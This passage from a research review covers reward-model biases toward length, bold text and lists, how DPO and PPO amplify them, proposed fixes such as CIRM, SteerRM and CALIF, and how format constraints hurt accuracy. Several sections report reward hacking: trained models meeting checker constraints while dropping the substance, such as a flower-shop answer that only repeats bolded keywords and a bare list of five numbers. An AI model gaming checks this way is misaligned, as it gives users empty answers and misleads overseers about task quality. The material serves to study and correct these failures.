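The selected neurons made up 1.7% of one reward model, GRM, and 0.085% of another, FsfairX. In the paper's example, a question about why leaves change colour, FsfairX gave −3.0312 to a long answer with bold text that invents an "autumn hormone", and −3.0468 to a short correct one. With CIRM, the scores were −3.1250 and −3.0625, so the correct answer scored higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the false answer's chance of winning fell by only two percentage points, from 50.4% to 48.4%.

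The benchmark results are similarly modest. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.96% to 89.13% for GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% for FsfairX. The table compares this correction with two others by their accuracy on RM-Bench. In the "easy" pairs, the right answer has the richer style, and in the "hard" pairs, the wrong one does. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Equal style | Hard |
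|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| GRM | length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| FsfairX | none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| FsfairX | length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| Tülu 3 | none | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| Tülu 3 | SteerRM | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off, in which gains on hard pairs come with lower accuracy on easy ones. It does so largely because it changes little, and it slightly lowered FsfairX's accuracy on hard pairs. On RewardBench, accuracy fell by about one point for both reward models when the right answer had fewer paragraphs. CIRM had almost no effect on the preference for bold text. When answers differed in bold text, GRM picked the one with more in 65.3% of cases without CIRM and 65.0% with it. For FsfairX, the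 share rose from 67.1% to 68.3%.

CIRM's benefits were larger when the researchers used the reward models to label preference data and trained two assistants on the labels with DPO. It raised the length-adjusted win rate in all four combinations, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. However, a model judge decided those wins, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have similar biases.

SteerRM makes a larger change. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, each active on only a few inputs. One feature, for example, responds to the double asterisks around bold text. The method switches off the ten features that respond most reliably to formatting. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy on hard pairs by 7.3 points on average and lowered it on easy pairs by 5.1. Part of that loss comes from easy pairs that the models had judged correctly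 only because they favored Markdown. Accuracy on pairs of equal style, a fairer test of the damage, fell by 1.0 point.

Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder correction, which subtracted the average internal difference between the Markdown and plain versions. One reward model's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on hard pairs but fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on easy pairs. The model had apparently begun to score plain text higher, whether or not the answer was correct.

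Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only the last step of the calculation. A typical reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score as w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. If C is the direction in which h moves as, say, length increases, the edited weights are

w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C.

At λ = 1 the score no longer changes along C, and smaller values remove only part of the dependence. For each feature, the method chooses the λ that changes the scores most without exceeding a fixed limit on lost accuracy. It then picks the edits that matter most for each new dataset. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. Fine-tuning the same models on pairs with altered features, an approach close to counterfactual augmentation, reached only 54.5%.

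A higher score on hard pairs does not guarantee a better assistant. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that removing one bias from a reward can lead training to exploit another, and that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out. They surveyed 30 published repairs, and none had been reported with the evidence needed to rule it out. In a small example from the CIRM experiments, an assistant trained with GRM's labels averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per answer. With the length penalty, the answers were shorter but averaged 0.66.

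### Few readers and artificial answers

The human verdicts in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* are an unreliable standard for some features. Agreement among the three readers was 85.7% for vagueness and 80.7% for structure, but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. The measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so its minimum is 66.7%. Random votes would average 75%. People tended to prefer shorter answers overall, but they hardly agreed about individual pairs. A model that disagrees with such a majority in 40% of cases may be no more mistaken than another human reader. Agreement was highest for vagueness, but those readers were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about.

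With 100 pairs per feature, a miscalibration of 40% also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. This is precise enough to show a difference between structure and sycophancy, but not to rank features with similar scores.

The answers are artificial. An instruction to make a text longer and change nothing else encourages padding, whereas people usually write longer answers because they have more to say. The readers' dislike of the longer versions may therefore not extend to ordinary long answers. A smaller concern is that the instruction for removing structure, as printed in the paper's appendix, is identical to the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that text, the two answers in a "structure" pair may have differed less than the researchers intended.

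All the queries were in English, and none followed an earlier conversation. A user who has already asked twice for plain prose would probably judge a pair of answers differently from someone who reads only the last message.

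## Training experiments: from a biased reward to a model's habits

A paired test can show that a reward model favours bullets, but not that training an assistant on the reward model's scores will produce more of them. To test that, researchers have to train the assistant and count its bullets before and after. They first ran this kind of experiment on length, which is easy to measure and often increased after preference training.

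### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains questions that need long answers, with human preferences between the answers. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes determine the better answer. RLCD contains conversations in which a model was instructed to write better and worse answers.

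Answers became longer in all three settings. To measure how much of the rise in reward this explained, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin:

share not due to length = average reward gain within bins / total reward gain.

Bins with more answers count for more in the average. The researchers also ran PPO without a reward model, using the formula 1 − |length / target − 1| as the reward. This reward is highest when an answer is exactly the target length, and it ignores the answer's content.

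| Data | Tokens before and after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the model before PPO. Language models judged the answers in place of human raters, and these judges may themselves favour long answers.

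The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%.

On WebGPT, answers from the model trained with length as its only reward averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the normal PPO answers, but won almost as often. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Training on length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged padding by repetition, so the model learned to write more descriptively instead.

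The bias toward length grew before PPO began. Human raters chose the longer WebGPT answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and the easy pairs were mostly those in which raters had preferred the longer answer.

Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models instead undervalue long correct answers. Training can also lengthen answers without a biased reward. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) examines GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to one prompt and spreads each answer's credit or penalty evenly over its tokens. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that an equally wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so training discourages long mistakes less. Longer answers after reinforcement learning are therefore not proof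 that the reward favoured length.

### Formatting in preference data and reward models

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues extended the question to formatting and traced it from preference data to the assistant's answers. They first counted features in four preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were longer in all four. In votes from Chatbot Arena, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected answers 160. In GPT-4's judgments on AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. Both people and GPT-4 also tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger.

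The differences were smaller in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following separately. Asking for specific ratings may have made GPT-4's judgments depend less on formatting, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

The researchers then tested seven preference models, a term that covers reward models and model judges. They collected answers that contained a feature and removed it to make 200 pairs per feature. The table shows the win rates of the formatted versions, counting a tie as half a win:

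| Preference model | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| Pairwise model based on Llama 3 8B | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 80% of pairs and rated 19% as ties. Two of the list figures are doubtful because the paper's detailed counts imply 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr.

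OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. It had a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the correct result, although Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people also tend to prefer more structured answers. The formatting probably suited some of these answers, since every pair started from an answer in which a model had used the formatting without being asked.

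A win rate also does not show how large a preference is. If a reward model scores two versions of a response equally except for a bonus for bold text, the bold version wins every pair whether the bonus is 0.01 points or 5. The larger bonus would have a far greater effect in training.

### A few hundred biased pairs

To test whether preference data can cause such a bias, Zhang and colleagues built a baseline dataset from UltraFeedback by removing every example with the format in question. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. Each mixture trained a new reward model:

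| Biased pairs added | Win rate of bold | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The collection had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed the formatted examples, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs per format, each win rate has a margin of error of up to seven points, so the overall rise is clear but the smaller steps could be noise.

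So few pairs can have this effect because the two answers in each pair have identical content. A reward model can reduce its loss on the pair only by scoring the format, and the rest of the data contains no examples of the format to counter this. Ordinary data has lists in both preferred and rejected answers, so 500 biased pairs would probably matter less there. The repair by Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar number of pairs to push preferences in the opposite direction.

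### From the reward to the answers

Zhang and colleagues next used these reward models to train assistants. They began with Llama-3-8B-it, Meta's tuned model, which wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst of the five, and the researchers trained the assistant on these pairs with DPO. Bold text and lists became more common with all four reward models, including the baseline. The reward model trained on additional bold-text pairs increased bold text the most.

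The same pattern appeared in best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the assistant. The assistant writes n answers and the reward model selects one. With the reward model that had been given both kinds of biased pairs, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Llama-3-8B-it already used both formats heavily. For a clearer test, the researchers switched to a Llama 3 model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They compared three methods. Offline DPO collects all its answers from the starting model. Iterative DPO does this in three rounds, with new answers from the latest version of the assistant each time. PPO also learns from new answers as it goes. The table adds two released models that other groups had trained from the same starting point, using reward models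 with more preference data and no deliberately added bias:

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% |
| RLHFlow iterative DPO (released) | 41.5% | 48.7% | 82.1% |
| OpenRLHF PPO (released) | 7.9% | 57.4% | 74.1% |

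The released models are the most useful for judging ordinary practice. RLHFlow's model used bold text more often than any model in the experiment, so an assistant can acquire a strong formatting habit without anyone deliberately introducing a bias. The two released models differ widely in their use of bold, although they share a starting model.

### Why a small bias grows

Part of the amplification follows from the mathematics of preference training. The training aims to raise the reward without moving too far from the starting model, and a number β sets the strength of that second requirement. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard formula for the ideal result:

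new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β).

Suppose the reward model adds a bonus δ to any answer with a list, and answers with and without lists otherwise earn the same rewards. Then

odds of a list after training = odds before × e^(δ / β).

If a model uses lists in 27% of its answers, and β = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the odds of a list rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the share of answers with lists rises to 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means labellers choose the list only 52.5% of the time. A slight preference in the data can therefore nearly double the use of lists. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it shifts the use of lists in the same direction.

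The formula would also amplify a bonus for correct content. However, training can only make an answer common if the model already produces it occasionally. Nearly any answer can become a list by changing a few tokens, whereas a better explanation may need knowledge the model doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues make this argument when they say format is easier to manipulate than quality, and their results are consistent with it. Iterative DPO raised the use of bold from 0.4% to 26.9%, while accuracy on GSM8K rose by less than four points and scores on a programming test fell slightly. The support is only partial because the training prompts did not focus on mathematics or code.

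On-policy training, in which the model learns from its own new answers, strengthens the effect. A reward model can favour bold text only when some of the answers it compares contain it. If 0.37% of answers contain bold text, about 2% of prompts would have at least one such answer among five independent samples. At 4.2%, the rate after offline DPO, about 19% would. Each round of iterative DPO therefore gives the reward model more chances to reward bold text, while offline DPO keeps using samples from the original model.

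The first round supports this explanation. After training on 20,000 pairs, the iterative model had about as much formatting bias as the offline model had after 60,000. Later rounds raised its bias well above that level, so fresh samples seem to have mattered more than the number of pairs.

### Imitation or reward

*Inverse IFEval* attributes formatting habits to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates tidy demonstrations. The experiments with Llama-3-8B-it show that preference training increased these habits, but they cannot rule out supervised fine-tuning as the origin, because the model already had the habits when the experiments began.

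Training on a reward model's scores can make a format more common even when the reward model has almost no preference for it. The baseline reward model favoured lists in only 51% of paired tests, but DPO with its scores still made lists more common. It may have rewarded something that tends to accompany lists, such as length or a more complete answer.

The model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, which used bold text in 0.4% of answers and lists in 27%, gives the best evidence for separating the two causes. In this pipeline, preference training produced nearly all the bold text, but about half the final rate of lists was already present before that stage. Zhang and colleagues do not report a count for the base model, so some of that 27% could come from the initial training on web text rather than from the demonstrations.

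Counts of this kind are rare for newer models, and the available results are mixed. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B for ten essays each. The base model's essays contained 28 Markdown features, and the tuned model's contained 5. The sample is small, and people seldom put bullets in essays, but the result shows that tuning does not always add formatting. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found that a tuned OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters put headings in nearly every output, far more often than human writers did.

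More studies have measured how varied a model's answers are at each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two branches of Olmo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model at every stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

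| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 |

The branches used the same sequence of methods with different data. The Think branch imitated reasoning by just two other models and lost most of its diversity at that stage. The Instruct branch used more varied demonstrations and lost more during DPO. The comparison is partly confounded because the Instruct branch began from the Think branch's fine-tuned model. Still, it suggests that which method causes a habit may depend on the data.

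Diversity and formatting can also change at different stages of training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many continuations stayed plausible as models from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF project wrote stories. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop, to 2.35, and DPO and PPO then lowered the figure only to about 2.2. In models from the same project, Zhang and colleagues found that bold text appeared almost entirely after supervised fine-tuning. Measuring diversity is therefore a poor substitute for counting formatting features such as bullets.

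Verbal habits are equally hard to trace. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted one overused Mandarin construction in 12 open models from different stages of training. Ten of them used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, while commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times. The human rate was 0.94. The difference presumably comes from something in the commercial models' training or data, which outsiders cannot inspect.

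### When the two causes mix

Preference training can also pass on the style of particular models without a biased judge. Some developers create pairs by having a large and a small model answer each prompt and always labelling the large model's answer as preferred. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show what happens if the two models differ in style. Suppose the large model uses lists in a share p of its answers and the small one in a share q. Someone who guesses the preferred answer only by looking for a list, and tosses a coin when both or neither have one, will be right with probability

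p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q).

With p = 70% and q = 30%, the guess is right 70% of the time. More data from the same two models does not weaken this clue, but using many models does if the one that writes more lists is sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected.

Curci and colleagues tested both approaches on a small OLMo 2 model. The original data, which used answers from many models and a model judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points and its IFEval score by 7.8. Data from single pairs of models lowered these scores by an average of 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. These results fit the idea that the assistant learned style instead of substance, though lower scores could have other causes. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the assistants they tested.

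Imitation and reward can also reinforce each other. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers with these words higher. Nerdy responses were 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers without that personality, and OpenAI found many such words in the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5.

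OpenAI's explanation is a loop in which a reward encourages a phrase, the model writes it more often, and some of that writing becomes demonstrations for later training. Formatting could spread the same way. If a new model learns to write lists from demonstrations by an older, preference-trained model, its developers would see the habit appear while the model trains on those demonstrations, even though a reward originally caused it. Since many demonstrations now come from other models, counting lists at each stage of a single model's training cannot fully separate the effects of reward and imitation.

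A better test would change the data and repeat the training. Ai2 (2026) reports that the research company Goodfire did this for a different problem, using Olmo's public preference data. After preference training, the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual preference pairs and tested targeted changes to them. The same approach could show how often Olmo would use lists if developers removed the pairs that favour them or rewrote its demonstrations as prose.

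### Remedies and their costs

Deleting formatted examples is the simplest remedy for a biased reward model. In Zhang and colleagues' data, this removed 57% of the preference pairs. The resulting reward model had no clear preference for bold or lists but was less accurate on RewardBench.

They had more success with a reward model that gives two scores, one for quality and one for format. It is trained so that the sum of the two predicts which answer people preferred. Another term in the loss pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with the number of bold words or list items, and the format score towards a high correlation. After training, developers are meant to discard the format score.

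Bold text was so rare that many training batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable. Penalising bold without allowing for this lowered accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench from 83.1% to 75.8% or less. The researchers solved the problem by grouping pairs with the format together and skipping the extra term in batches without it. The table compares deletion with this final version, using a RewardBench from which they had removed pairs where only one answer had the format:

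| Measure (%) | No remedy | Deletion | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of bold | 89.0 | 49.0 | 50.5 |
| Win rate of lists | 92.5 | 52.5 | 53.0 |
| Accuracy, chat | 98.3 | 92.2 | 97.2 |
| Accuracy, hard chat | 71.4 | 64.4 | 72.8 |
| Accuracy, safety | 83.1 | 75.5 | 82.9 |
| Accuracy, reasoning | 85.1 | 81.4 | 89.7 |

The two-score method removed most of the bias with little loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used the corrected reward model to rank existing assistants but did not report training a new assistant with it. That test would be useful because their baseline had no clear preference for lists and still increased the use of lists. An earlier version of the method, ODIN, separates quality from length. According to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), ODIN mainly shifted the preference from very long answers to medium ones.

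Penalizing length has had mixed results. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted points for long answers during PPO, training failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72 but won only 44% of comparisons with normal PPO. Balancing the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones worked very well on Stack, where answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148 and won 57% of comparisons. But balancing left the WebGPT reward model barely better than guessing, at 52.6% accuracy, and hardly changed the correlation with length on RLCD.

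Penalizing length can shorten a model's answers but also make them less accurate and more overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and deducted points for every token. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Models trained without the penalty showed neither change. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt use tokens, so a model trained to be brief drops them. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have missed the problem.

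DPO has its own versions of these remedies. A common one, which *Olmo 3* (2025) uses, divides each answer's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens, so that an answer does not count for more just for being long. *BA-DPO* (2026) compares other methods on preferences from human annotators. One of them, R-DPO, removed 77% to 89% of the extra length DPO had added, but overcorrected, leaving the model with a slight preference for shorter answers. Another, SamPO, produced longer answers than ordinary DPO. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that ordinary DPO did better than a length-regularised version for the Ling models, particularly in mathematics and coding.

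The Ling developers also used preference training to improve formatting. After DPO, they found that answers were poorly organised and did not always follow formatting instructions. They added a round of DPO on pairs with the same reasoning but different formatting, and all seven scores in their comparison rose. Zhang and colleagues had used the same kind of pair to plant a bias. Such pairs teach a model to follow formatting instructions if the preferred answer is the one in the requested format, but they teach a habit of using bold if the preferred answer is always the one with bold text.

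## When satisfying the constraint costs the answer

A model can follow every rule about form and still give a worse answer than it would have without them. This drop in quality is easiest to measure on tasks with a known solution, such as math problems, because researchers can count correct answers with and without the constraint.

### The dispute over JSON

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested several models on reasoning and classification tasks under four conditions. The model answered in ordinary text, answered in text and then converted the result, followed a written instruction to use a format such as JSON, or used JSON mode, a provider's setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. On the reasoning tasks, accuracy generally fell as the format constraints became stricter. On classification, JSON mode often did as well as ordinary text or better, perhaps because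 it restricted the model to the permitted labels.

Some of the largest losses had specific causes. When asked to join the last letters of several names in JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it gave its answer before working it out. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON of any kind and 23.4% when it prescribed a schema. Unreadable output probably explains much of that fall, since 60% of the model's JSON answers on GSM8K could not be parsed. Tam and colleagues argue, however, that unreadable output was not the main problem, since two other models produced almost none and still lost accuracy.

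In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt of .txt, a company that works on constrained decoding, blamed the prompts. One of the original JSON-mode prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving a schema. Kurt wrote fuller prompts for Llama 3 8B and found that constrained decoding slightly improved accuracy on all three reasoning tasks, from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on last letters, and from 41% to 44% on tracking shuffled objects.

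In this rerun, however, Kurt's prompt for free generation also asked for JSON on two of the three tasks, as Castillo (2024) noted in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*. On those tasks, the comparison shows that enforcing JSON did no harm when the prompt already requested it, but not whether the request itself did harm. Castillo repeated the test with a plain-text prompt for free generation, and Llama 3 8B still did about equally well with plain text and JSON. So did GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K and last letters. Poor prompts had exaggerated the harm from JSON, but with better prompts GPT-4o-mini still did worse with JSON on shuffled objects. It scored 95.1% in plain text and 79.7% to 89.8% in three versions of JSON output, and adding worked examples to the prompt widened the gap to over 20 points.

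### What newer models show

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separately measured the effects of requesting a format and of enforcing it. They tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. All six open-weight models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, lost accuracy on average. Requesting a format lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6.

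Three of the four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when a format was requested in the prompt without being enforced. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when a grammar forced it to write XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

A likely reason for the losses is that formatted answers leave less room for reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of them were shorter than the same model's free answers. Correct answers became wrong most often where the format had changed their length most, whether by shortening or lengthening them. The losses mostly disappeared when the model worked through the problem before formatting, either in hidden reasoning or by answering freely and reformatting in a second call. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a one-call version in which the model writes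 freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the decoder enforces the structure.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a much larger loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose score on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. The difference from Lee and colleagues' result is probably due to the schema, since Fan's required not just reasoning and an answer, as theirs did, but also separate fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of each step. When Fan requested the same content in prose, Haiku scored 80.7%, so the extra content explains only a small part of the loss. Much of the rest came from answers cut off at the length limit.

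Fan attributes the loss to formatting competing with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so models with capacity to spare lose nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits this explanation, scoring 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON. But Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate in free text, so a developer could not have predicted from those scores which model would lose accuracy in JSON. Stronger models can also lose some accuracy. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

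Other kinds of constraint can also cause errors. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took problems that a model had solved and turned five features of its solution, such as its length and method, into constraints, so the model had already satisfied all five while answering correctly. With the constraints added, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91.4% of the problems again, and models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved 65% to 82%.

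Part of that loss is due to chance, since a model may fail a problem on a second attempt. Qi and colleagues partly controlled for this by lengthening the mathematics prompts without adding constraints. Six models then solved 93% to 98% of the problems again, and adding the constraints lowered those figures by three to eight percentage points.

### Training on the checker's verdict

Checker-reward training can create a larger conflict because it rewards the model for satisfying constraints even if the answer gets worse. Pyatkin and colleagues call its use for instruction following IF-RLVR. The model writes 16 answers to each request with one or more added constraints, and GRPO training rewards each answer for every constraint it satisfies.

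The method raised the scores of a version of Tülu 3 8B that had finished DPO. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and its score on IFBench, whose constraints were not in the training data, rose from 25.5 to 44.6. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed, so the training seems to have affected how the model answers more than which problems it can solve.

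In one extreme case, the reward allowed a trained model to leave the question unanswered. The prompt asked for the price cut that would maximise a flower shop's profit, and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The model wrote the keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned the price.

### Full credit for a poor answer

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in leading models. They gave each IFBench answer two scores. The first is the usual program-scored result, which they call constraint satisfaction. The second is response quality, marked from 1 to 10 and averaged across three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

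Models that satisfied constraints more often tended to give lower-quality responses. All the models that the researchers tested without constraints answered well, so the high-satisfaction models were not worse at the requests themselves. Adding a constraint lowered their quality the most.

In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation when it received only the request, and the judges' average mark was 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker gave this full credit, but the judges gave it 2.00. The difficulty of the constraint hardly excuses this answer, since an explanation containing five numbers is not especially hard to write.

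A high rank on IFBench may therefore partly reflect a model's willingness to sacrifice the answer.

A comparison of models from different companies cannot show that checker rewards are responsible, because the models differ in many other ways. Olmo 3 allows a closer comparison, between versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave lower-quality responses. That training stage also covered other tasks, so the instruction checkers may not have caused the whole decline.

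### The part of the problem that a checker ignores

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the reward leaves out. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y an answer. A model that follows instructions well should favour answers that are probable given both x and c:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it does not affect which one is best. Taking logarithms, the best answer is the one that maximises

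log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The first term measures whether the answer satisfies the constraints, and a checker is a good substitute for it. The second measures how likely the answer would be as a response to the request alone, which a checker does not measure. For the prompt about leaves, only the second term could rank the good answer above the empty one.

The obvious repair is to reward the second term as well. Yoon and colleagues measured it as the average log-probability per token, which the model from before the training assigns to the answer when it sees only the request:

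ℓ(y) = (1 / number of tokens) × Σ log π(token | request, earlier tokens).

Values closer to zero mean a more predictable answer. When the researchers rewarded predictability directly, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are very predictable. Its average answer length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

### CALIF, region by region

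Their proposed method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards predictability only within a range. Before training starts, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The score ℓ of the constrained answer sets the lower bound, ℓ₀, and that of the unconstrained answer sets the upper bound, ℓ₁. With V as the share of constraints that a new answer satisfies, the reward is:

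| Where the new answer falls | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| below ℓ₀ | V | it may serve the request worse than the original model did |
| from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | V + 0.1, if V is above 0 | it fits the request at least as well as before |
| above ℓ₁ | 0 | it may be predictable only because it repeats itself |

Suppose the bounds are −1.5 and −0.8, and three answers satisfy every constraint. A bare list of keywords with a value of −5 gets a reward of 1, a proper explanation at −1.2 gets 1.1, and a repeated phrase at −0.3 gets 0. The bonus is small, but GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. When all the other answers pass, the bonus determines which of them the model learns to prefer. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, ℓ₁, no answer gets a bonus, and answers above ℓ₁ still get 0.

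Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without thinking, and Tülu 3 8B. The averages over these five set-ups on IFBench were:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| checker reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality at its original level but achieved only about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of the gain it gave up was worth little. For example, one answer met its constraint but only listed four musical terms, when the user had asked for their definitions.

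Removing the lower bound reduced Qwen3-1.7B's quality to 2.16, the same as with the checker reward alone. Removing the upper bound reduced it to 3.51 and made the answers longer.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model worked less well than CALIF. When the penalty was strong enough to restore Qwen3-1.7B's original quality, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2 to 23.0, compared with 28.8 under CALIF.

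The improvement also carried over to tests that score answers with rubrics. Across AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, CALIF beat the untrained versions in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checker alone beat them in 14. On AdvancedIF's single-message prompts, for example, the share of Tülu 3's answers that met every criterion rose from 27.7% to 28.4% with checker-only training and to 32.9% with CALIF. Checker-only training did better than CALIF in four comparisons, all on ComplexBench's format score, which is closest to what the checkers reward. The 45 comparisons are not independent, because several use different scores for the same answers.

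### How much of the loss is avoidable
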